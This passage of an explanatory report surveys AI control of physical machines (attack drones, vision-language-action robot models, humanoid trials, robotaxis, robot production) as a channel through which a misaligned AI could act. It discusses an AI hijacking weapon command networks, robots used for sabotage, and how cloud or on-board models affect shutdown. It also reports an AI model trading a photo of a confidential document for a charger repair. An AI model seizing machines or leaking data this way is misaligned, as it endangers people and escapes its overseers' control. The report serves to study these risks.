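Most of the small attack drones that both sides use in Ukraine have human pilots, who steer by live video. Jamming often breaks the radio link near the target, so manufacturers have added software that can steer the drone the rest of the way, without a signal, to a target the pilot has selected on the screen. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Many long-range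 drones also fly programmed routes without a pilot. Software therefore does much of the navigation, but people still choose most of the targets.

Some weapons leave more of the choice of target to software. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at enemy radars. Its operators choose the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar.

Software can also recommend targets to people. In 2024, the magazine +972 reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed the account. If it is accurate, people still formally made the decisions but added very little judgment of their own. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force",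 but it does not require a person to approve each strike.

The software on an attack drone is usually specialised for recognising objects and steering, and could not plan a campaign. A misaligned AI system would have to reach the drones from outside, by breaking into the command network or through a connection an army had already set up. That connection could give it control of many weapons. But small drones typically fly for less than an hour, and soldiers have to charge, arm and launch them.

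## How does an AI model control a robot?

An AI system that broke into a waterworks could open valves and stop pumps, but it could not mend a burst pipe. Most existing machines do only one job each. Controlling robots, the fourth channel, would remove that limit if one robot could do many jobs, including ones nobody had programmed it to do.

### Why programmed robots need tidy surroundings

A classical industrial robot repeats motions that an engineer has programmed. The engineer guides the arm through a series of positions, and the arm returns to them thousands of times a day, often to within a fraction of a millimetre. The program needs no information about the part the arm picks up, because a conveyor or clamp always puts it in the same place.

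This fails when objects vary. If a cup is five centimetres to the left of its expected position, the gripper misses it. Many factories use a camera to correct for the position of a known part, but a kitchen has cups of many shapes, some upside down and some behind a saucepan. A programmer would have to write rules for all of them. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, a Google DeepMind announcement, Parada (2026) says that most robots still perform narrow, repetitive tasks by following either a fixed program or a human operator.

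### One command, step by step

The main alternative is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained to connect pictures with text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential example from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. A model of this kind handles the command "put the cup in the sink" as follows.

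1. The robot's cameras take two or three pictures, and sensors report the angle of each joint.
2. The network converts the pictures, the words and the joint angles into lists of numbers. Training has taught it to relate these to one another, so that the word "cup" affects how it uses the part of the picture that shows the cup.
3. A smaller part of the network, called the action expert, uses those numbers to produce a batch of 50 movements. Each movement is itself a short list of numbers, such as a target angle for every joint and a width for the gripper.
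4. A simple feedback controller drives the motors towards each target in turn.
5. After carrying out some of the batch, the robot takes new pictures and the process repeats.

The model does not need a written plan for the whole job. If the cup slips, the next pictures show it lying on its side, and the model adjusts the robot's movements to suit, if its training covered something similar.

π0 has about 3.3 billion parameters, of which the action expert accounts for 300 million. Black and colleagues chose a fairly small model partly because a robot cannot wait long for its next movement.

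### Movements as tokens

*ActionCache* (2026) divides vision-language-action models into two classes by how they output motion. Models in one class generate movements the way a chatbot generates text. A chatbot repeatedly chooses a token, usually a word or part of a word, from a fixed list. A robot model can choose movements this way if its designers divide each joint's range into numbered steps.

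The rounding makes the robot's movements less precise. Suppose a joint turns through 180 degrees and the designers divide that range into 256 steps. Each step is about 0.7 degrees, so rounding can put the end of a 60-centimetre arm almost 4 millimetres off target. That is accurate enough for picking up a cup but not for threading a needle.

Generating tokens can also be slow, because the model produces them one after another. A batch of 50 movements for seven joints would need 350 tokens. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) cites FAST, a method that compresses the movements into fewer tokens. Physical Intelligence, which developed FAST, says it made training general robot models five times faster.

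### Flow matching

Models in the other class produce the whole batch at once as continuous numbers. Many of them use flow matching, which starts with random numbers and turns them into movements over a few steps. Some image generators work similarly.

For training, the developers take a batch of movements A from a recorded demonstration and a batch of random noise ε of the same size. They mix the two in proportions set by τ, a number between 0 and 1:

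A_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. The network receives the mixture, the value of τ, the pictures, the instruction and the joint angles. It then predicts a velocity v, meaning the direction and rate of change that would carry the noise to the demonstration. As *ScaleVLA* (2026) sets out, the correct velocity is A − ε, and training reduces the squared error:

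loss = ‖v − (A − ε)‖²

Black and colleagues print the correct velocity with the opposite sign, but their own rule for generating movements works only with this version.

In an example with a single number, the demonstrated value is 1.0 and the noise is −0.6. At τ = 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × (−0.6) + 0.25 × 1.0 = −0.2. The correct velocity is 1.0 − (−0.6) = 1.6. If the network predicts 1.3, the squared error is 0.09, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

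When the robot is working there is no demonstration to aim for, so the network relies on what it has learned. It starts with fresh noise and repeatedly moves a small distance δ along the velocity it predicts:

A_(τ+δ) = A_τ + δv

π0 takes ten steps with δ = 0.1. If the noise is again −0.6 and the network predicts 1.6 every time, ten steps add 10 × 0.1 × 1.6 = 1.6 and the result is 1.0, the demonstrated value. *ScaleVLA* needs only four steps.

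Flow matching is more complicated than training a network to predict the movement directly, but direct prediction can fail when there is more than one good way to move. Suppose half the human demonstrators reached round the left side of a saucepan and half round the right. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the middle, which sends the arm into the pan. The early steps of flow matching also average over both routes. But as the numbers get closer to one route, the demonstrations on that side count for more, so the arm goes left or right depending on the starting noise.

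### The time limit

A batch of 50 movements, carried out at 50 per second, lasts one second. If the model takes longer than that to produce the next batch, the robot runs out of movements and has to stop or hold its position.

π0 meets this limit easily. With three cameras and a consumer graphics card, Black and colleagues measured 14 milliseconds for encoding the images, 32 for processing the pictures and instruction together, and 27 for the ten flow-matching steps. The total of 73 milliseconds is less time than the robot takes to carry out four movements.

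The robot should not carry out the whole second of movements, however, because they all depend on old pictures. With robots that make 50 movements per second, Black and colleagues computed a new batch after every 25 movements. Even then, if a cup slipped just after the cameras took their pictures, the robot might not react for more than half a second.

Shorter batches make the robot quicker to react but leave less time for computing. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes real-time chunking, which eases this problem by computing the next batch while the robot carries out the current one. It also steers the new batch to agree with the movements already under way, since the arm might otherwise jerk when it switches batches. Physical Intelligence trained its newer model, π0.7, with simulated delays of up to 12 movements, or 240 milliseconds at 50 movements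 per second.

### A slow model to plan and a fast one to move

If a model took three seconds to reason about each picture, the robot would have no instructions for about two of those seconds. Developers therefore often split the work between a slow model that decides what to do next and a fast one that moves the joints. The Figure and NVIDIA systems in the table are earlier examples of this split.

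| Developer and system | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini Robotics 2 (July 2026) | Plans the steps and watches video to check progress | Turns each step into movements of the whole body |
| Physical Intelligence, π0.7 (April 2026) | Writes the next short instruction; a separate model can draw the intended result | Produces 50 movements at a time |
| Figure, Helix (February 2025) | 7 billion parameters, updating 7 to 9 times a second | 80 million parameters, updating 200 times a second |
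| NVIDIA, GR00T N1 (March 2025) | Interprets pictures and instructions about 10 times a second | Outputs movements about 120 times a second |

In Google DeepMind's system, the planning model uses the fast model as a software tool, much as an AI agent uses a browser. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) says developers can also give the planning model other tools, such as navigation software or Google Search. In one set of tests, a person operating the robot remotely carried out the planner's instructions. Such a planner could presumably switch between directing robots and directing people without much change.

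Judging whether a step has worked is still difficult. Hansen and Xu report that when the planning model sorted video frames into five levels of progress, from just started to nearly finished, it chose the right level 57.4% of the time. Random guessing among equally common levels would be right 20% of the time.

The split also affects safety. The fast model receives an instruction such as "pick up the bottle" but not the reason for it, so it cannot refuse on the grounds that the larger plan is harmful. Any check for harmful plans has to sit in the planner or outside the system. People can read the planner's instructions when they are in English, as in π0.7, but in Helix and GR00T N1 the slow model passes the fast one a list of numbers, which is much harder to inspect.

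Where a robot's models run affects how people can stop it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a model that runs on the robot's own computer. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has offered customers models that run in the cloud. A cloud-controlled robot would lose contact with its model if its internet connection were cut, but a robot with all its models on board could keep going until somebody switched it off or its battery ran out.

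### Where the training data come from

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Nobody had a comparable collection of recorded robot movements, so developers combine data from several sources.

| Source | Cost | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot at a distance | High: an operator and a robot for every hour recorded | Variety, and usually a record of touch |
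| Simulation | Low per hour once somebody has built the simulated world | Accurate friction, soft materials and clutter |
| Video of people | Very low for existing footage | Joint commands and forces; human hands also differ from grippers |
| The robot's own practice | High: robot time, repairs, and people to reset and score attempts | Successful examples of tasks the robot cannot yet do |

Teleoperation gives the cleanest data because it records the camera images together with the exact commands that worked. Black and colleagues trained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, most of it their own recordings from seven kinds of robot doing 68 tasks. At 2,000 working hours a year, 10,000 hours is five years' work for one operator. A company could pay for many times that much, but a million hours would take 500 operators a full year, plus robots and homes or workshops to use them in.

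The other sources partly make up for what teleoperation lacks. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that scaling up models enables them to learn robot tasks from video of people. A month earlier, it described a model that became faster and succeeded more often through practice. Practice can take a robot beyond the demonstrations because the robot tries variations and training favours the ones that work.

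Training a model on a mix of all these recordings can teach it bad habits. To deal with this, Physical Intelligence labelled the recordings with how fast and how well the robot had performed, according to *π0.7* (2026). The model can then learn what objects do from a clumsy attempt without copying the clumsiness, because the developers ask for fast, high-quality work at run time.

Data from one robot can also help another. Parada says that Google DeepMind's on-device model adapts to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Physical Intelligence got π0.7 to fold laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its recordings of folding came from much smaller arms. It folded T-shirts successfully in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators trying the task on those arms for the first time. The operators would probably have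 improved with practice, so the result shows good transfer between robots rather than skill equal to a person's. Such transfer greatly reduces the new data needed to control many kinds of machine.

### Does more data reliably help?

More training data seems to help, but its variety matters more than the number of hours. In 2024, Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that a robot's performance in new settings improved along a roughly predictable curve, called a power law, as they added new places and objects to its training. Adding more demonstrations with the same objects in the same places soon stopped helping.

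Physical Intelligence's experiments support the same conclusion. When the company removed the most varied fifth of π0.7's robot data, the model did substantially worse on short unfamiliar tasks than when it removed a random fifth. In another experiment, the company trained versions of the model on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of its laundry recordings, and on all of them. When training included the quality labels, performance kept rising as the data grew, even though the average quality fell. Without the labels, extra data could make the model worse.

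The start-up Generalist claimed in November 2025 that its model's errors in predicting movements fell predictably as it trained on more data, up to 270,000 hours. That is encouraging for robot developers, but accurate predictions of the next movement don't guarantee that a robot will finish a job. A small error while grasping a cup may cause the robot to drop it, while a larger error in mid-air may have no effect.

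Even a predictable improvement can require much more varied training. If each tenfold increase in the variety of training halved a robot's failure rate, going from 40% failures to 5% would take three halvings, and therefore a thousand times as much variety. Nobody has established the actual rate of improvement for robots in general.

π0.7 can combine skills it learned separately. Physical Intelligence asked it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, although the company had collected no demonstrations of that task. The robot made several false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person gave it instructions in everyday language, one step at a time, such as opening the basket and picking up the potato. The company then used those instructions to train a planner, without recording any new movements, and the robot did the task on its own.

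A later search of the training data found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with related material from an outside dataset, so the task was less novel than it first looked. In Physical Intelligence's own tests, π0.7 succeeded 60–80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks or robots, compared with more than 90% on many familiar tasks. Such models may perform differently in homes and factories.

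### Robots that run on code written by chatbots

A general language model can also direct a robot without being trained to move its joints. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes an entry in a competition for simulated robots, says language models can choose among skills a robot has already learned, write control code, or direct a lower-level model. The entry relied mainly on a vision-language-action model but gave 14 tasks to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, which could solve some tasks that the vision-language-action model could not. Slow models are easier to use in a simulation, which can pause while the model computes, than on a real robot, where objects keep moving in the meantime.

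Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested code-writing on real robots. Eight employees, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to make robot dogs fetch beach balls, four with access to Claude and four without. They first drove the robots with the manufacturer's controller. Then they had to connect their own computers, read the cameras and other sensors, and write software to drive the robots. Finally, they tried to make the robots find and fetch the balls by themselves.

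The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot, where the other team followed incorrect advice online and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously. There were only two teams, and their members normally used Claude every day, so the result is weak evidence of how much anyone else would benefit.

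The mistakes show how code can fail in the physical world. The Claude team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, but overlooked the other team, who were sitting at a table less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot in time. The Claude team also trained its software to look for a green ball, then put the ball on artificial grass that was also green.

Within a year, much of this work no longer needed human programmers. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Both human teams had finished four of the tasks, which took the team without Claude 361 minutes and the team with an older Claude model 181 minutes. Opus 4.7 completed the same four in an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials.

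The model still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. People using a handheld controller had fetched it by watching the ball and correcting each nudge. A more experienced researcher wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the hardware could do the task.

Ilie and colleagues note that none of their tests required Claude to design the low-level control of the robot's motors. The speed-up is therefore evidence about writing software for unfamiliar equipment, which was most of the work in the first experiment, rather than about skilled movement. This ability is still important, because a robot that already walks or grips well needs only commands, and an AI agent with access to one could apparently start commanding it within minutes.

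### The dispute over touch

A humanoid robot has a roughly human upper body, on legs or wheels, and is meant to work in places built for people. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has called the idea of humanoid robots as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). His *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* argues that the current approach to training these machines will not make them dexterous, despite the billions of dollars going into it.

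Brooks argues that people handle objects largely by touch, which video does not record. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors. Video of somebody striking a match shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or when the match begins to slip. Brooks points to an experiment in which numbing a person's fingertips made lighting a match take about four times as long, although the person could still see. He also argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images because engineers had spent decades working out how to capture the right signals, and that they have no such tradition for touch.

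One reply is that robots without humanlike touch already do more than this argument implies. Parada reports that Google DeepMind's model can tie knots and seal a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand. π0.7 makes espresso, folds laundry and peels vegetables with simple two-fingered grippers. Cameras pick up some effects of force, such as cloth stretching, and joint sensors can detect when resistance keeps an arm from reaching its target angle. But these examples come from the developers' own demonstrations, and Parada's announcement gives no success rates for the knots or the bag.

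Another reply is that developers do not have to rely on video. A robot can learn through practice which movements succeed, even if nobody has recorded the forces involved, and manufacturers can put pressure sensors in its fingers. This is a better reply to the claim that robots cannot become dexterous than to Brooks's complaint about data, because sensors produce useful training data only once many robots have them, and readings from one fingertip design may be of little use for another.

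Brooks seems right that video alone leaves out something important, but it is much less clear that today's robots won't become dexterous by other means. Researchers could test how much touch matters by training the same robot twice, with and without readings from its fingertips, and giving it tasks in which its cameras can't see the point of contact, such as finding a key in a coat pocket.

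## How reliably do AI-controlled machines work outside the laboratory?

Most of the evidence that robots can tie knots or peel vegetables comes from the companies that build the robots. A video of one success shows that a robot can do a task, but not how often it fails or how much help it had.

### What to ask of a robot demonstration

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a typical demonstration, in which a humanoid robot walks around a full-sized kitchen and unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes. Figure says that nobody intervened or reset anything. To judge the robot's reliability, it also helps to know whether it had seen the kitchen before, how many times it tried, how fast it worked and who measured its performance.

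The setting matters most for a robot that is supposed to do many jobs. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) argues that the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects, rather than agility or dexterity. Helix 02 relied on data from the same surroundings where the robot would later work, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). The dishwasher film is therefore weak evidence of how well the robot would do in a different kitchen.

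A few successful trials are also weak evidence that a robot is reliable. If a robot succeeds in all of 10 trials, we can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is above about 74%, because a robot with that rate would succeed 10 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure. Videos can also make robots look faster than they are, because companies often speed them up.

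Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said in February 2025 that a "fleet" of its humanoids was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until sometime in March, a Figure robot had only practised at the factory outside production hours. After that, a single robot did the same limited task during production.

Researchers can test robots under careful controls. *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models* records trials that compared robot models in random order over 1,800 real-world runs, without the evaluators knowing which model was in control. The trials also measured success separately from partial completion. A robot that puts 13 of 14 toys in a basket scores 93% on completion but zero on success, so a headline figure can depend heavily on which measure it uses.

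### How small errors add up

Suppose that a robot has the same chance p of getting each step of a job right, that the steps are independent, and that one failed step ruins the job. The chance of finishing n steps is then pⁿ. At 98% per step, that is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67 for 20 steps, and 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36 for 50.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
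| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 98%, but the robot notices nine in ten failures and tries once more | 98% | 95% | 89% |

The robot in the last row does almost as well as the one in the row above, although it is twenty times as likely to fail on its first try at a step. Noticing mistakes and retrying can therefore help nearly as much as avoiding mistakes, unless the mistake can't be undone, as when a robot drops a glass. But planning models are still poor at judging whether a step has worked.

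Real failures are correlated. A robot that can't handle dim light may fail at every step in a poorly lit house but at none in a bright one. When failures cluster, more whole jobs succeed than the formula predicts, but the robot hardly ever works for some customers.

### Chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure's test of a newer model, Helix 2.5, answers more of these questions than most company tests do. The company took robots to 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data, and had them tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Figure's announcement, copies the counts from the company's chart.

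| Whole job | Trials completed | Without the human data | Implied success per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) | 94% |
| Four towels folded and in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) | 89% |
| Two pillows and both sides of a duvet in place | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) | 91% |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) | |

The human data come from Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday activities, which volunteers record with phones and wearable cameras. Alexander Levi's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* reports that, by Figure's account, Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, which would be roughly 50,000 hours a day. The last column of the table applies the formula above in reverse and does not come from Figure. It assumes that there are 14 toys and that the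 items are equally difficult and independent.

The comparison between the two versions is good evidence that Index helped. Both had the same design and the same training on the three chores. Infobae reports that the evaluation was blind and that Figure set the scoring rules beforehand. A run counted as a failure if anyone had to step in for safety. Figure reports 9% for the weaker version in its text, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3%.

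The 56% is harder to interpret, because Figure picked the chores and trained a separate version of the model for each one on data from other places. The time limits were also generous, at one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. Most people can fold a towel in several seconds. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently peer-reviewed the results. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

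Even a fairly high success rate per object would not be enough for a household. To clear all 14 toys in 95% of attempts, the robot would have to succeed with 99.6% of individual toys, which means reducing its failure rate per toy from about 6% to 0.4%.

Independent tests of such models are rare. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of a version of π0, the Physical Intelligence model, in their own laboratory. On average, it got about 42% of the way through a task. The model was older than Figure's and the tasks were different, so the results are not directly comparable, but the trials suggest that robot models can do much worse when somebody other than the developer chooses the tasks.

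### Factory work

Factories are easier for robots than homes are because the same parts keep arriving in much the same place. At ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of car parts, humanoid robots called Kuavo reportedly succeed more than 98% of the time and take 35 to 40 seconds per part, while a skilled worker takes about 15 seconds.

A worker at that speed could handle 1,920 parts in an eight-hour shift, while a robot taking 37.5 seconds per part would need 20 hours for the same number. If the robot failed with 2% of them, there would be about 38 failures a day, or nearly two an hour. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether the robot can recover by itself. Picking up the part again takes it only about half a minute, but if its failures jam the line, a person has to stay nearby all day.

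The best-documented trial in a Western factory took place in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. A Figure 02 robot picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them, three at a time, on a fixture where ordinary industrial robots welded them. BMW Group reports that the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives the same totals and lists three targets: a cycle of 84 seconds, correct placement in more than 99% of cycles, and no shift in which a person had to pause or reset the robot. Neither account gives the rates the robot achieved.

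At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles. Over 1,250 hours, that is roughly 24 cycles an hour, or one every 150 seconds, which is far slower than the target. The robot itself may not have been slow, because it would have had to wait whenever the line stopped. The total hours are also fewer than BMW's description suggests. They amount to 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays, while BMW describes ten months of daily shifts.

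The accuracy target is also less demanding than it sounds. At 24 cycles an hour, a robot that loaded correctly 99% of the time would still make two or three mistakes in every ten-hour shift. It could meet the target of no interventions only if it corrected those mistakes itself or the line could keep running despite them.

The number of human interventions per hour would be the most useful single figure for judging how many people a fleet of humanoid robots needs, but companies rarely publish it. The closest available figure is a claim, reported by Infobae, that Helix 02 ran a logistics operation autonomously for 200 hours.

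BMW has found the results good enough to continue. In June 2026, BMW Group (2026) announced that the newer Figure 03 would start a less orderly job at Spartanburg, picking unsorted parts out of large containers and arranging them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs. In Leipzig, the company is testing a wheeled humanoid from the technology firm Hexagon in battery assembly. BMW says these machines complement its existing automation, especially in monotonous or physically demanding work.

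### Language models as robot planners

A robot with excellent hands would still be unreliable if the model directing it made poor decisions. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested decision-making separately. The researchers, from Andon Labs, the company that helped run the AI-managed shops, put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera and no arms. The models only had to give simple commands, such as to drive forward, turn or go to a point on a map, so the results did not depend on skilled movement.

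The full task was to deliver butter to someone in an office. The researchers also tested five parts of it separately and gave each model five attempts at every task.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
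| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Three human operators controlled the robot remotely with the same tools as the models, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. Each model had only 30 runs, and Gemini led Claude by just one. The gap between the models and the people is far too large to be chance.

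Several of the failures were basic mistakes. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later. Claude turned the robot back and forth to get a better look at the bags, lost track of the robot's position and gave up. When planning a route, the models repeatedly chose points in a straight line towards the target, even when walls were in the way. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% score on that task mostly to luck, because the robot sometimes drifted round the corner after enough failed attempts.

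Extra training for robotics did not help. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had adapted for reasoning about physical surroundings, averaged 27%, well below the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models succeeded, they finished faster than people, but the researchers had designed the controls to suit models.

AI companies have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are a poor guide to what current planners can do, but newer models may still fail in the same ways. A model can become much better at mathematics without learning that people sometimes leave their desks, and when it controls a robot in a building, such gaps can have physical consequences. During testing, one model drove the robot towards some stairs to photograph them as a warning, misjudged the distance and sent it over the edge.

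### Robotaxis

The largest record of AI-controlled machines working among the public comes from robotaxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 3,000 of them in early 2026 and was giving around 400,000 paid rides a week. In late 2025, the Chinese company Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week.

Waymo's cars appear to be considerably safer than human drivers. In a peer-reviewed paper from 2025, the company's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated crash rates for human drivers in the same cities. The robotaxis had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or a death, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. American regulators require companies to report such crashes, so outsiders can check Waymo's counts. Deaths alone are still too rare to compare, because at the American average of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million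 miles, human drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths over 56.7 million miles.

Other companies have done worse than Waymo. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the business. Waymo's record is therefore evidence of what the best system can do in carefully chosen cities, after years of work there.

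Driverless taxis still rely on human staff. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise employed about 1.5 workers per vehicle and that staff intervened remotely every 2.5 to 5 miles. Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for its whole fleet, or roughly one for every 43 cars. These assistants respond to requests from the car's software, for example about whether a lane is closed, but the software normally keeps control of the driving.

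A small number of remote assistants can support a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and sent requests for confirmation that they could proceed. The requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them, and stationary cars blocked the streets.

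Driverless cars took decades to develop. In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and Waymo opened the first fully driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, 25 years after the Carnegie Mellon trip.

### Will general robots take as long?

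A prediction for general robots based on robotaxis depends heavily on the chosen starting point. Eleven years passed between the start of Google's project and the Phoenix service. If the equivalent starting point for general robots is 2023, when Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, an early vision-language-action model, the same interval ends in 2034. If the starting point is the humanoids of the 1990s, the interval would already have ended.

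There are good reasons to expect general robots to develop faster than self-driving cars did. Their developers start with large pretrained models, which engineers did not have in 2009. Mistakes also usually do less harm, because a robot can pick up a towel it has dropped, while a car at motorway speed may have no time to correct an error. Companies can also sell robots that do one job behind a barrier, or that call a human operator when they get stuck, long before they have a machine that can do everything.

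On the other hand, a car's task is simpler in several ways. It has to control its speed and direction and avoid touching anything, whereas a household robot has to touch things all day. Roads have markings, signs and rules that most people follow, but kitchens aren't standardised. Waymo could also put its software into cars that manufacturers had spent a century improving, with workshops and spare parts already available, while makers of humanoid robots are still learning which joints break.

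Different uses will most likely arrive many years apart. Robots have already begun doing repetitive factory jobs, though slowly. A robot that a family could leave alone with a toddler and a hot stove might well take as long to arrive as the robotaxi did, because it would have to make dangerous mistakes about as rarely in a much less predictable place.

A robot that works only half the time could still be good enough for a single act of sabotage. But keeping power stations running without people would require robots to complete long chains of tasks every day, with nobody available to fix failures.

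### What the machines still need from people

Before AI-controlled machines can work outside the laboratory, people have to prepare the site. At its Spartanburg factory, BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved 5G coverage, Market Business News reports. BMW Group says its IT, workplace safety, production and logistics staff all had to be involved from an early stage. Home robots are introduced with less preparation but more supervision. 1X's $20,000 humanoid, NEO, has basic autonomy, and buyers can book a remote expert to oversee unfamiliar or complicated chores.

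Charging is the easiest of these needs to automate. The Butter-Bench robot drove back to its dock, and BMW says that Figure 03 charges wirelessly. But people can still use a machine's reliance on a charger to influence it, sometimes in unwelcome ways. Sharrock and colleagues made Claude Opus 4.1 believe that its battery was low and its charger was broken. They then offered to fix the charger in exchange for a photograph of a confidential document on somebody's laptop. The model sent the picture, though it may not have understood that the document was confidential.

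Repair is much harder to automate. Figure 02's forearm failed more often than any other part because its motors, wiring and electronics had to fit into a small space and got hot. Engineers redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model. Figure describes the hardware failures at BMW as "minimal" but does not say how many there were.

An invented figure shows how quickly a fleet could run down. Suppose that each robot works 20 hours a day and suffers a disabling fault once every 500 hours on average, at random. The share still working after 30 days without repairs is

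e^(−600/500) ≈ 0.30,

and after 90 days it is under 3%. If faults were ten times rarer, about 70% would still be working after 90 days, but fewer than a quarter would last a year. Robots that could repair one another would change this, provided that they had spare parts and were not all broken themselves.

Machines also get stuck on problems that a person could fix in seconds. Most of Waymo's robotaxis cannot close their own doors, and they cannot safely drive off with one open. In early 2026, the company was testing a program in Atlanta that paid couriers from the delivery service DoorDash to go to stranded cars and close their doors.

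## How many robots are there, and how fast could more be built?

The humanoids that companies are testing in homes and on assembly lines make up a tiny share of the world's robots. Most robots in commercial use are mechanical arms bolted to factory floors. About 5 million of these industrial robots were in use at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Factories installed just over 600,000 that year, 354,000 of them in China. The stock grew by only about 410,000, so nearly 200,000 older machines must have dropped out of the count. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which would be steady growth of about a third over four years.

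The world now has 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 people employed in manufacturing, or one for every 66, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). South Korea has about one for every nine.

The next table compares humanoids with other machines. The figures for industrial, professional and consumer robots come from the federation. Its professional and consumer figures, from *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), cover only the 238 suppliers in its sample, so the true totals are probably higher. The figures for drones and four-legged robots come from Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report by the research institute Epoch AI.

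| Kind of machine | Made, sold or installed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Consumer robots, mostly for household jobs such as vacuuming | 34.2 million |
| Drones | About 16 million |
| Industrial robots | Just over 600,000 |
| Professional service robots, such as warehouse carriers and floor cleaners | Almost 250,000 |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 |
| Humanoids | 7,000 to 18,000, depending on who is counting |

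### Why the humanoid counts disagree

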